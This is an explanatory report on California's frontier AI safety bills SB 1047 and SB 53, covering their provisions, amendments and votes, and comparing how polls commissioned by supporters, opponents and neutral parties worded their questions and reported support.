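# Polls for and against California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, and whether public opinion mattered

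## The two bills, the veto and the signing

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models of their time. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that relies mostly on disclosure. Before the veto, organisations for and against SB 1047 had each published polls in which most Californians with an opinion seemed to agree with them. Pollsters typically described the bill briefly, then asked respondents for their opinion of it.

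### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model, adapting it by further training, took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model commits with little human supervision; and other harms of similar gravity.

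Under SB 1047, before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

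Developers would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers. It would also have set up planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

The attorney general would enforce the bill and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. For a first violation, the main penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it could reach 30 percent. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

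In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and denied that they would impose exorbitant costs on startups. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, disagreed. It argued, among other things, that developers had to claim the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities before training a model, but could find out whether the model qualified only by training it. The committee also found the exemption confusing and removed it, which left every developer of a covered model with all the bill's duties.

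### What changed in August 2024

On 15 August 2024 the Assembly's appropriations committee passed SB 1047 with a long list of amendments, and revised texts followed on 19 and 22 August. Pollsters were asking Californians about the bill that summer, so a poll question that described it accurately in July could be inaccurate by September, especially about the regulator and the penalties.

Until August the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to review developers' certifications, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general. The amendments removed the division, and Fortune (2024) reported that the proposal for a new regulatory body had gone. But the Board of Frontier Models, which was to have supervised the division, stayed in the bill and grew from five members to nine. Its new job was to approve regulations drafted by the existing Government Operations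 Agency. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 16 July 2025, still described the board as "a new state agency". A pollster who told respondents in September that SB 1047 would create a new regulator was therefore exaggerating, but the claim had some basis.

The amendments narrowed the penalties more clearly. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, but the final text supports his account. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. They made the $10 million floor for fine-tuning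 permanent, which put small firms that adapt other companies' models further beyond the bill's reach. A poll question that mentions fines for breaking the rules but not harm fits the July text better than the one Newsom received.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers the same subject as SB 1047 but drops most of its requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), covers the near-final text. The law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heavier duties only on those with annual revenues above $500 million.

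These large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents. Catastrophic risk here means the chance that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law sets no standard that the framework has to meet. Large developers must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

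All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers or violations. It also revives CalCompute, at first only as a group of experts who will design the cluster once the state provides money.

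Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, require a shutdown capability, mandate outside audits or create a board. The Department of Technology will advise the Legislature on updating the definitions but cannot change them itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 allowed for a first offence at its lowest threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that SB 53 created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

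SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. A large developer that fails to publish a required document can face a penalty even if nobody is harmed, whereas the amended SB 1047 tied its main penalty to harm or an imminent threat.

SB 53 also changed before it became law. The July version, with the committee's amendments, required yearly outside audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. By September the bill no longer required audits, the threshold had risen to $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Polls about SB 53, like those about SB 1047, therefore need to be compared with the version of the bill that existed when they were taken.

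### Timeline

The dates and votes for SB 1047 below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill tracker's record of each official action.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 15–22 August 2024 | The Assembly amends the bill |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
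| 29 August 2024 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces an expert working group |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| Spring 2025 | The Senate passes an early version of SB 53, 37–0 |
| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes its final report |
| July–September 2025 | The Assembly amends SB 53 |
| September 2025 | The Legislature gives SB 53 final passage, with votes from both parties |
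| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

The vote counts that Senator Scott Wiener's office announced for SB 1047 differ from the official record by one vote in each house. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave the Assembly vote as 49–15, and a day later *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave the Senate vote as 29–9.

Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, although the August amendments had softened the bill. The bill got 48 votes in the Assembly, where it needed 41 to pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, so in practice the decision was Newsom's.

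The 37–0 vote on SB 53 is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because senators voted before Wiener rewrote the bill in July to follow the working group's report. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led that group. They endorsed no particular bill, but their report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In its signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented the law as building on that report.

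### Who backed and who fought the bills

In California a bill has an author, who is a legislator, and often also sponsors, which are outside organisations that help to draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research non-profit;
- Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy and corporate power;
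- Encode Justice, a youth-led group on AI policy that now goes by Encode.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the California Chamber of Commerce each commissioned polling on SB 1047, meaning they paid for it, controlled the questions and decided whether to publish the results.

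Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet took the milder position of "oppose unless amended". One of their objections was that the revenue threshold would exempt small developers of dangerous models.

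The AI companies' positions changed more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Newsom in 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its harms, but still had some reservations. In 2025 it became the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, and Meta called the law a positive step.

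SB 1047's backers made public opinion part of their case. Senator Scott Wiener's office told reporters that polls had repeatedly found overwhelming support in both parties. After the veto, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said the decision exposed "a dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action", in a statement that Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Whether the polls support that charge depends partly on what polls measure.

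### How to read a poll

A pollster questions a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand people to estimate the views of a larger population. The choice of population matters. Some pollsters report on all adults, others on registered voters, and others on likely voters, the people they expect to vote based on past turnout or stated intention. How people are chosen for the sample also matters. Some pollsters draw names at random, for instance from the voter file, while others use an opt-in web panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys online.

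No sample matches its population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers, counting some for more and others for less. Suppose 40 percent of a sample has a college degree but only 30 percent of voters do. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.75 of a person (30 divided by 40) and everyone else as about 1.17 (70 divided by 60). This corrects the balance of education but not of traits the pollster did not measure, such as an unusual interest in technology among people who take surveys online.

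The margin of error is how far a poll result could vary because of who happened to be sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When opinion is evenly divided, this is about 3 points for 1,000 people and a little over 4 for 500. The margin on net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, can be nearly twice as large, so a 6-point lead among 500 people may be due to sampling alone.

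The formula covers only sampling error. Putting a slanted question to 10,000 people reduces that error but doesn't remove the bias in the wording. When two polls on the same bill differ by tens of points, sampling error is too small to explain the gap, which must come from the wording, the answer options or the kind of people in the sample. The first thing to check is the topline, the published wording of each question with its overall percentages.

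Even a flawless poll of this kind records only which side people take. It doesn't measure salience, which is how much attention and weight voters give an issue. Two people may both tell a pollster that they support a bill on AI safety, when one has followed it for months and would vote against a governor who vetoed it, and the other first heard of it in the pollster's question. They count equally in the published percentages, but a governor deciding whether to sign has far more reason to worry about the first.

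## The polls each side commissioned on SB 1047

Almost every poll on SB 1047 came from an organisation that had already taken a side. Between May and September 2024, groups that wanted the bill to pass published five polls in which they alone controlled the questions, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. In the one poll published by the California Chamber of Commerce, support was 28 percent. The pollsters described the bill to respondents in very different ways, and comparing each description with the bill's text at the time shows how accurate it was.

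### David Binder Research, May 2024

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the first poll. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely voters for the *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) between 18 and 22 May, by phone and online, in English and Spanish. The firm selected people from the voter file by their voting history, which is a better basis for generalising to the electorate than an opt-in web panel. It reported a margin of error of 3.5 points.

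The question described a proposal that would make California companies test the next generation of the most powerful AI systems for safety risks before releasing them. A company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" if testing showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as disruption of the financial system, a shutdown of the power grid or the creation of biological weapons. The state attorney general could hold a company accountable if it failed to test or add safeguards.

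Seventy-seven percent of respondents supported the proposal, and 55 percent supported it strongly. Support was 82 percent among Democrats and 73 percent among both Republicans and independents. Overall support rose to 82 percent after respondents received more information about the bill's "core provisions". The firm's summary includes neither that information nor a figure for opposition. Two thirds of respondents didn't trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety, and 86 percent called AI safety regulation an important priority for California.

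*‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), an issue of Politico's California newsletter, Playbook, reported the 77 percent as support for SB 1047. Those respondents supported a one-paragraph summary of the bill. The published question does not name the bill or include any argument against it.

The summary was accurate but incomplete. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the same basic duties to assess the model before release and put reasonable safeguards in place. But David Binder Research left out other provisions in the committee's analysis: outside audits from 2028, yearly certifications, a shutdown capability, a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and penalties based on the cost of the model.

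Some of the omitted provisions predated the poll. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis from that spring already included the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Respondents heard nothing about the division or what the bill would cost.

### The AI Policy Institute, July and early August 2024

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank founded by Daniel Colson, campaigns for stricter regulation of AI and is open about using polls to get it, though it was not a sponsor of SB 1047. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, the press release for its July poll, states that AIPI's mission is to show lawmakers how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI planned to use polling to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI safety, and it wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion". These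 aims don't make its numbers wrong, but they are a reason to read its questions closely, which is possible for the July poll because AIPI published the toplines.

The first poll, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), reached 1,000 Californians through web panels on 9 July. Its main question named the bill and described it in one sentence as requiring companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and making them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Respondents then read arguments from both sides. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents said the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, drive companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest. They also accused supporters of "fear mongering".

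Fifty-nine percent supported the bill, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were not sure. Democrats favoured it by 71 to 10, independents by 51 to 24 and Republicans by 44 to 33. Republican support was much lower than the 73 percent David Binder Research found in May without giving respondents an opposing argument, though the two polls also differed in their samples and answer options.

AIPI also asked about eight provisions of the bill separately. Safety measures for advanced models had 74 percent support, and liability for catastrophic harm had 70 percent. The least popular provision was the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that the May question had left out, with 53 percent in favour, 13 percent against and 34 percent not sure.

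If the bill passed, 52 percent wanted Newsom to sign it, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent were not sure. AIPI's press release called support for the bill "overwhelming". The Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with the risks of AI, released the same poll on 23 July in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), which also used the word. "Overwhelming" is a strong word for 59 percent support, and especially for the 52 percent who wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

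AIPI reported a margin of error of 5.2 points, although the simple formula gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people. The wider margin probably accounts for weighting, which makes a sample less precise than its size suggests. If so, the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 355 people, which is still enough to establish a 39-point lead.

AIPI's description of the bill was milder than the bill's text at the time. The California Legislature's text of 3 July made it unlawful for a developer to fail to meet any of its safety duties, and from 2026 a court could impose the 10 or 30 percent penalty even if the failure had harmed nobody. AIPI told respondents only about liability after a catastrophe. It included the opponents' complaint about red tape in its question but did not describe the requirements, which included annual certifications under penalty of perjury, outside audits and fees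 to fund the new division.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled another 1,000 voters online on 4 and 5 August, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Its press release, *Poll*, reported that 65 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support had risen by six points since July and opposition by five, so the main change was that fewer people were undecided. Net support barely moved, from 39 points to 40.

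Much of this second poll was about amendments that the AI company Anthropic had proposed. AIPI asked respondents to choose between keeping the bill's provisions and softening them:

- 69 percent wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17 percent preferred liability only after a catastrophe.
- 69 percent wanted broad protection for whistleblowers, including contractors, and 17 percent wanted it narrower.
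- 56 percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16 percent wanted to remove it.
- 51 percent opposed letting companies redact their published safety protocols and 25 percent would have allowed it.

A campaign group had designed the poll to prevent concessions, and Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood. Ten days later the Assembly's appropriations committee weakened the bill. Calvin's summary shows that, besides abolishing the division and narrowing the penalties, the amendments allowed companies to redact their protocols for public safety or confidentiality, and relieved contractors of the duty to run their own whistleblowing programmes. Some of what the majorities wanted survived. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before it caused harm, and contractors' employees kept their whistleblower protection.

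### The California Chamber of Commerce, August 2024

The Chamber's pollster, Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 likely voters online between 9 and 12 August, less than a week after AIPI's second poll. The bill's text had not changed in between. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) reported that 46 percent opposed the bill (21 percent strongly), 28 percent supported it (11 percent strongly) and 26 percent were neutral. Net support was therefore minus 18 points, compared with the plus 40 AIPI had just found.

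Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, gave a margin of error of 3.09 points. That is the result of the standard formula for a random sample of 1,005 people, so it doesn't account for weighting or for how the firm found its online respondents. Even with a wider margin, sampling error would not come close to explaining a gap of 58 points.

Rosenblatt's memo reproduces five questions. The first two asked how much people had heard about AI and whether they viewed it positively. The third began with a passage about California's history as a leader in technology and the benefits many people expect from AI. It then cited unnamed experts who estimated that AI could bring the state $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. Finally, it asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80 percent of respondents said it was very or somewhat important.

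The question about SB 1047 came next. It described the bill in three steps:

1. The bill would create a new state regulatory agency to "determine how AI models can be developed".
2. "Small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats".
3. Some people said that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could lead companies to leave the state or the country, taking investment and jobs with them.

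Respondents then gave their opinion in light of "everything you just read". They had read nothing about safety tests, cyberattacks, biological weapons or any other reason for the bill, and the question did not mention that SB 1047 was about safety. The fifth question, on whether the federal government or the states should set AI policy, came after the one about the bill.

Rosenblatt's summary goes further than the published answers. It lists as a finding that voters "express great concern" that legislation such as SB 1047 could hold back innovation and damage jobs and the economy. Bold Decision didn't ask respondents whether they had that concern in any of the five questions. It presented the argument about jobs and then asked whether they supported the bill.

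#### The "new regulatory agency"

This part of the question had a basis in the July text, which created both the Frontier Model Division and a board to supervise it. They would sit within an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, but "new regulatory agency" is a fair everyday description of them. The division would review certifications, charge fees and issue standards, including ones that spelled out developers' duties in more detail. From 2027 it could also change the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law.

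The division could not have "determine[d] how AI models can be developed". The bill required developers to consider its guidance, along with that of other standard-setting bodies, but did not require them to follow it. Developers also did not need the division's permission to build a model. The Assembly committee had stressed in June that SB 1047 did not create a licensing regime.

The phrase "orders from state bureaucrats" was a less accurate description of the bill. The fines were for breaking duties written into the bill, and the attorney general would have had to win them in court. The Labor Commissioner could also have sued, but only over the whistleblower protections.

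#### The "small startup companies"

Penalties of tens of millions of dollars were possible under the July text, because the maximum grew with the cost of the model, but the description of who would pay them was misleading.

The bill covered new models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, regardless of the company's size. According to The American Prospect, that was more than the estimated cost of any known model at the time. A startup with few employees but a lot of investment could pass that threshold and might have owed the fines. But few people who read "small startup companies" would have pictured one that spends $100 million on a single training run.

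The Chamber had a better case on fine-tuning. In July the bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, 30 percent of the computing threshold for a new model, with no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning on this scale would cost about $30 million, far more than most small firms could afford. But the price of computing tends to fall, and from 2027 the new division could have set a lower threshold. Startups therefore had some reason to worry about the long term until 15 August, when the amendments set a minimum cost of $10 million.

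A week after that change, the California Chamber of Commerce was still making a broader version of the argument. Its *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) relied on an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which predicted that SB 1047 would create substantial uncertainty about liability for both startups and established companies. That is a legitimate objection, but it is much weaker than the statement Bold Decision gave respondents as fact, that the law would require small startups to pay if they disobeyed officials.

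### The "push poll" dispute

The Chamber publicised its result in late August, just before the final votes in the Legislature. By then the August amendments had removed the division and narrowed the penalties, so the poll described a version that lawmakers were no longer considering. Politico's California newsletter reported that more voters opposed SB 1047 than supported it before the Chamber had published the poll's wording. The newsletter also mentioned that other polls had found very different views. Garrison Lovely, who covered the episode for The American Prospect, reported that the full results went up quietly "sometime in the afternoon or evening".

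Senator Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill". Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Both had an obvious interest in discrediting it. But a Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill also told Lovely the question was "really badly biased", and expressed surprise that it had produced only 46 percent opposition.

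Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the passages on financial penalties. The July text supports the Chamber on the size of the fines and the existence of a new regulator, but not on the rest of the question. Its opening findings do mention startups, as companies that should have access to computing power.

"Push poll" is a serious accusation in its strict sense. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters, uses the term for political telemarketing disguised as a survey. The caller wants to change many voters' minds and has little interest in their answers. AAPOR (2022) lists the usual signs: one or a few questions about a single candidate or issue, descriptions that are all negative or all positive, a hidden or false company name, and often many thousands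 of calls.

The Chamber's poll does not fit that definition. Bold Decision questioned 1,005 people, within the range of 400 to 1,500 that AAPOR considers typical of genuine surveys, and reported their answers under its own name. Misleading a thousand people could not have swung opinion in a state as large as California. If the poll was meant to persuade anyone, its targets were the politicians and journalists who would see the results.

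It looks more like a message test, which campaigns use to find out how voters respond to their arguments. AAPOR accepts that such tests may sound like campaign advertising. The Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, likewise accepts in its statement *Push polls* that serious polls can contain "push" questions, even ones with incorrect information, without becoming campaign advocacy. But AAPOR still holds message tests to the ethical standards of any other poll, and asks whether they include false or misleading statements. The Chamber's question included both, since "orders from state bureaucrats" was wrong and "small startup companies" gave a false impression of whom the bill covered.

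The Chamber's use of the result was a separate problem. A message test shows how people respond to one side's case, so a fair headline would have been that 46 percent opposed the bill after reading the arguments against it. Rosenblatt's text does say that voters answered "when presented information" about the proposal, but its heading is simply that 46 percent oppose SB 1047. The sponsors' 77 percent has the same weakness, because those respondents had heard only about the dangers the bill was meant to prevent. However, David Binder Research's description of the bill was incomplete, while parts of Bold Decision's were untrue.

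### Late August and September 2024

AIPI's third poll, released at about the same time as the Chamber's, found 70 percent support for SB 1047. Its main question began with the same sentence about safety tests and liability as in July. The strategist who had criticised the Chamber's poll thought this question much fairer because it "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", though one could dispute AIPI's choice of arguments.

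The August amendments also made AIPI's sentence more accurate, because the largest penalties now depended on harm or an imminent threat. But the sentence still made the bill sound narrower than it was, because it mentioned only catastrophic harm. In the California Legislature's final text, a violation that injured one person, damaged property or led to a theft could be enough for a penalty.

In September, a poll that neither side had commissioned gave the bill's supporters a figure to cite. The Latino Community Foundation (2024) surveyed 902 Latino voters in California with the firm BSP Research, by phone and online, in English and Spanish. Two charitable foundations paid for the poll, which mostly concerned the coming elections and the cost of living. Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?*, a report from the *Sacramento Bee*, noted that the Latino Community Foundation released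 the results less than two weeks after lawmakers had sent Newsom several AI bills. It also reported that 56 percent saw AI as "just a new tool", while 44 percent thought it a bad idea that would eliminate jobs.

The foundation's announcement reported broad support for regulating AI but did not mention SB 1047. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's backers, publicised a figure of 75 percent support for the bill, citing question 34 of the survey, but did not give the question's wording. The figure also can't be applied to Californians in general. The foundation described Latino voters as a strongly Democratic part of the electorate, and Democrats were more favourable to SB 1047 than other voters in every poll that reported results by party.

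Economic Security Project Action cited the 75 percent in a press release about its own poll. It had commissioned YouGov to question 1,136 registered voters across the United States online between 11 and 13 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) describes the bill almost word for word as David Binder Research had in May, but adds an opening that says the bill could have national effects because so many AI companies are based in California.

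The results were almost the same too. Seventy-eight percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were not sure. Strong support was 54 percent, compared with 55 percent in May. Since two firms using different methods and sampling different populations got nearly identical answers to nearly identical paragraphs, an unusual sample probably doesn't explain the high support in either poll. But people might have answered differently if they had been given a fuller description of the bill.

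YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, this time without offering "not sure" as an answer. Eighty percent said he should sign it and 20 percent said he should reject it. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) put the 80 percent figure in its headline, and stated that the sample was national and that a co-sponsor had paid for the poll. But most of those voters lived outside California and had no vote on Newsom's future as governor. When AIPI had asked Californians much the same question in July, a third were not sure.

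### What respondents did not hear

By September, the description of the bill that YouGov had taken from the May poll was four months old. It was still broadly correct about testing and safeguards, but it did not tell respondents that developers would have to pay for an outside audit every year from 2026, that the bill could keep a model off the market, or that a court could award damages as well as penalties. It also now made the bill sound tougher than it was on one point, because it suggested that the attorney general could hold a company accountable simply for failing to test. Under the final text, a failure that had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat could lead to a court order but not to the main penalty.

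The table compares the main questions in four of the polls. It leaves out separate questions about individual provisions.

| | David Binder Research, May | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | YouGov, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 77% | 59% | 28% | 78% |
| Oppose | Not published | 20% | 46% | 12% |
| Dangers the bill addresses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Argument against the bill | No | Yes | Yes | No |
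| New regulator | No | No | Yes | No |
| Size of the penalties | No | No | "Tens of millions" | No |
| $100 million threshold | No | No | No | No |

The threshold is the most telling omission because both sides left it out. Respondents who knew that SB 1047 applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train could have judged for themselves whether it threatened small startups. It would also have helped the bill's supporters answer the charge that the bill would hit small developers hardest, but AIPI put that charge to respondents in July without mentioning the threshold.

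On 13 and 14 September, AIPI ran another poll together with an economist who opposed the bill, so it no longer had sole control of the wording (AI Policy Institute, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 2024).

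## Polls that neither side controlled

In two polls from September 2024, no campaign group had sole control of the questions. The AI Policy Institute wrote one of them with a critic of SB 1047, and academics at three Californian universities ran the other. Both pollsters questioned likely voters while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, and found that a majority supported it, with support about 40 points ahead of opposition.

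### Why AIPI worked with a critic

AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, drafted the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. AIPI's headline calls Ball an economist, but his background was mostly in state and local policy and, more recently, AI.

In an adversarial collaboration like this, people who disagree settle on a test before they know the result. Each side can reject wording that favours the other, and both will find it harder to dismiss an answer they dislike.

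According to AIPI's press release, the collaboration was a response to "criticism of past public opinion research" that had found wide support for the bill. The release doesn't list the criticisms or attribute them to anyone, including Ball. But the "fear mongering" line in AIPI's July question was an obvious weakness, because it made opponents sound as if they dismissed the dangers of AI altogether.

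Ball did not dismiss them. On a podcast recorded after the veto, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, Ball agreed that "the risks are serious" and made more specific objections to SB 1047:

- The bill would discourage open-source models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. A company that releases such a model can't see what people do with it, so it would struggle to limit its liability. Ball found it very hard to imagine how the bill could be compatible with open-source versions of much more capable models.
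- Nobody knew what "reasonable care" would mean for such a new technology, or when a model would have "materially enabled" a disaster.
- The bill would have reached almost every AI company in the world, because nearly all of them do business in California. Ball therefore thought that federal politicians had a legitimate reason to intervene.

Ball preferred to start with transparency from the leading companies, and thought audits and whistleblower protections might be worth passing separately. Other opponents might have drafted a different question with Colson. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, had focused on startups and jobs.

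### What the joint question told people

The poll's first question is almost 150 words long. It gives the bill's full title and describes new requirements for developers of large AI models in California, including safety protocols, audits and compliance certification. It also says the bill would create a state board to regulate these models and let the attorney general sue over violations.

Respondents then read one argument from each side. Opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. Supporters warned that people might use future models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and said California had to make sure developers took precautions.

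The opponents' case closely matches Ball's main objection. The supporters' case is much the same as in July, so the main changes were to the opponents' argument and the description of the bill. The two arguments are nearly the same length, at 37 and 39 words.

The two arguments are equally long but may not be equally persuasive. Most people can picture a biological weapon, but the question doesn't explain what open-source AI is or how a safety bill could harm it. The supporters' argument also came second, whereas in July the opponents' argument did. A pollster can check whether the order matters by reversing it for half the sample, but AIPI's release doesn't mention doing so. The bill's official title, which begins with "Safe and Secure Innovation", may also have helped the supporters' side.

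The question described the final bill more completely than the questions in most earlier polls did. It mentioned audits and the board, although it slightly exaggerated the board's role. It left out the August limits on the main penalty and the $100 million threshold, though "large AI models" gave some idea of the bill's scope.

### The first result: 62 to 25

AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September through online panels. Sixty-two percent supported SB 1047, 25 percent opposed it and 13 percent did neither. Support was 68 percent among Democrats, 58 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans.

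The reported margin of error was 3.5 points, or about 6 points on the 37-point lead, so sampling error can't account for the result.

The lead was also close to the 39 points AIPI had found in July and the 40 points in early August. That it hardly fell once Ball helped to write the opponents' case suggests that the "fear mongering" line had not been responsible for much of the earlier support, but does not prove it, because the bill, its description and the population surveyed had all changed as well. Support was eight points lower than the 70 percent that The American Prospect reported for AIPI's late-August poll, so the new wording may have reduced support somewhat.

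Respondents in both the joint poll and the Chamber's poll read that the bill would create a new regulator. In the joint poll, 62 percent supported the bill, while Rosenblatt reported 28 percent support in the Chamber's poll, so the mention of a regulator is unlikely to explain the Chamber's result by itself.

### How the lead shrank

In their next comparison, Colson and Ball gave respondents a fuller version of the opponents' case, which was that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that legislation should deal with current harms instead, and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. This time 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. Democrats sided with the supporters by 61 to 24 percent and Republicans by 46 to 35 percent.

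Another question listed people and organisations on each side. The supporters included most of the state legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, Elon Musk, the service workers' union SEIU California, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives; London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco; and many academics, civil society groups, startups and investors. Forty-eight percent sided with the supporters, 33 percent sided with the critics, and 19 percent were unsure.

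The lead had fallen from 37 points to 15. Compared with the first question, support for the bill was down 14 points, opposition was up 8, and the share on neither side was up 6. The remaining lead is too large for sampling error to explain, but supporters were no longer a majority.

Democrats account for much of the change. Sixty-eight percent supported the bill in the first question, but only 50 percent sided with its supporters after seeing the names. The drop was 13 points among independents and 6 among Republicans. Democrats may have shifted more because Pelosi and Breed are prominent Democrats, and many voters take cues from politicians they trust.

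However, the poll can't show that the names caused the drop, because the same question also introduced new arguments, including the critics' claims that the bill was vague and would burden startups disproportionately. Colson and Ball also asked which side people agreed with more, rather than whether they supported the bill. Someone could find the critics more convincing on several points and still want the bill to pass. To isolate the effect of the names, Colson and Ball would have needed to give everyone the same arguments but show the names to only a random half of the sample.

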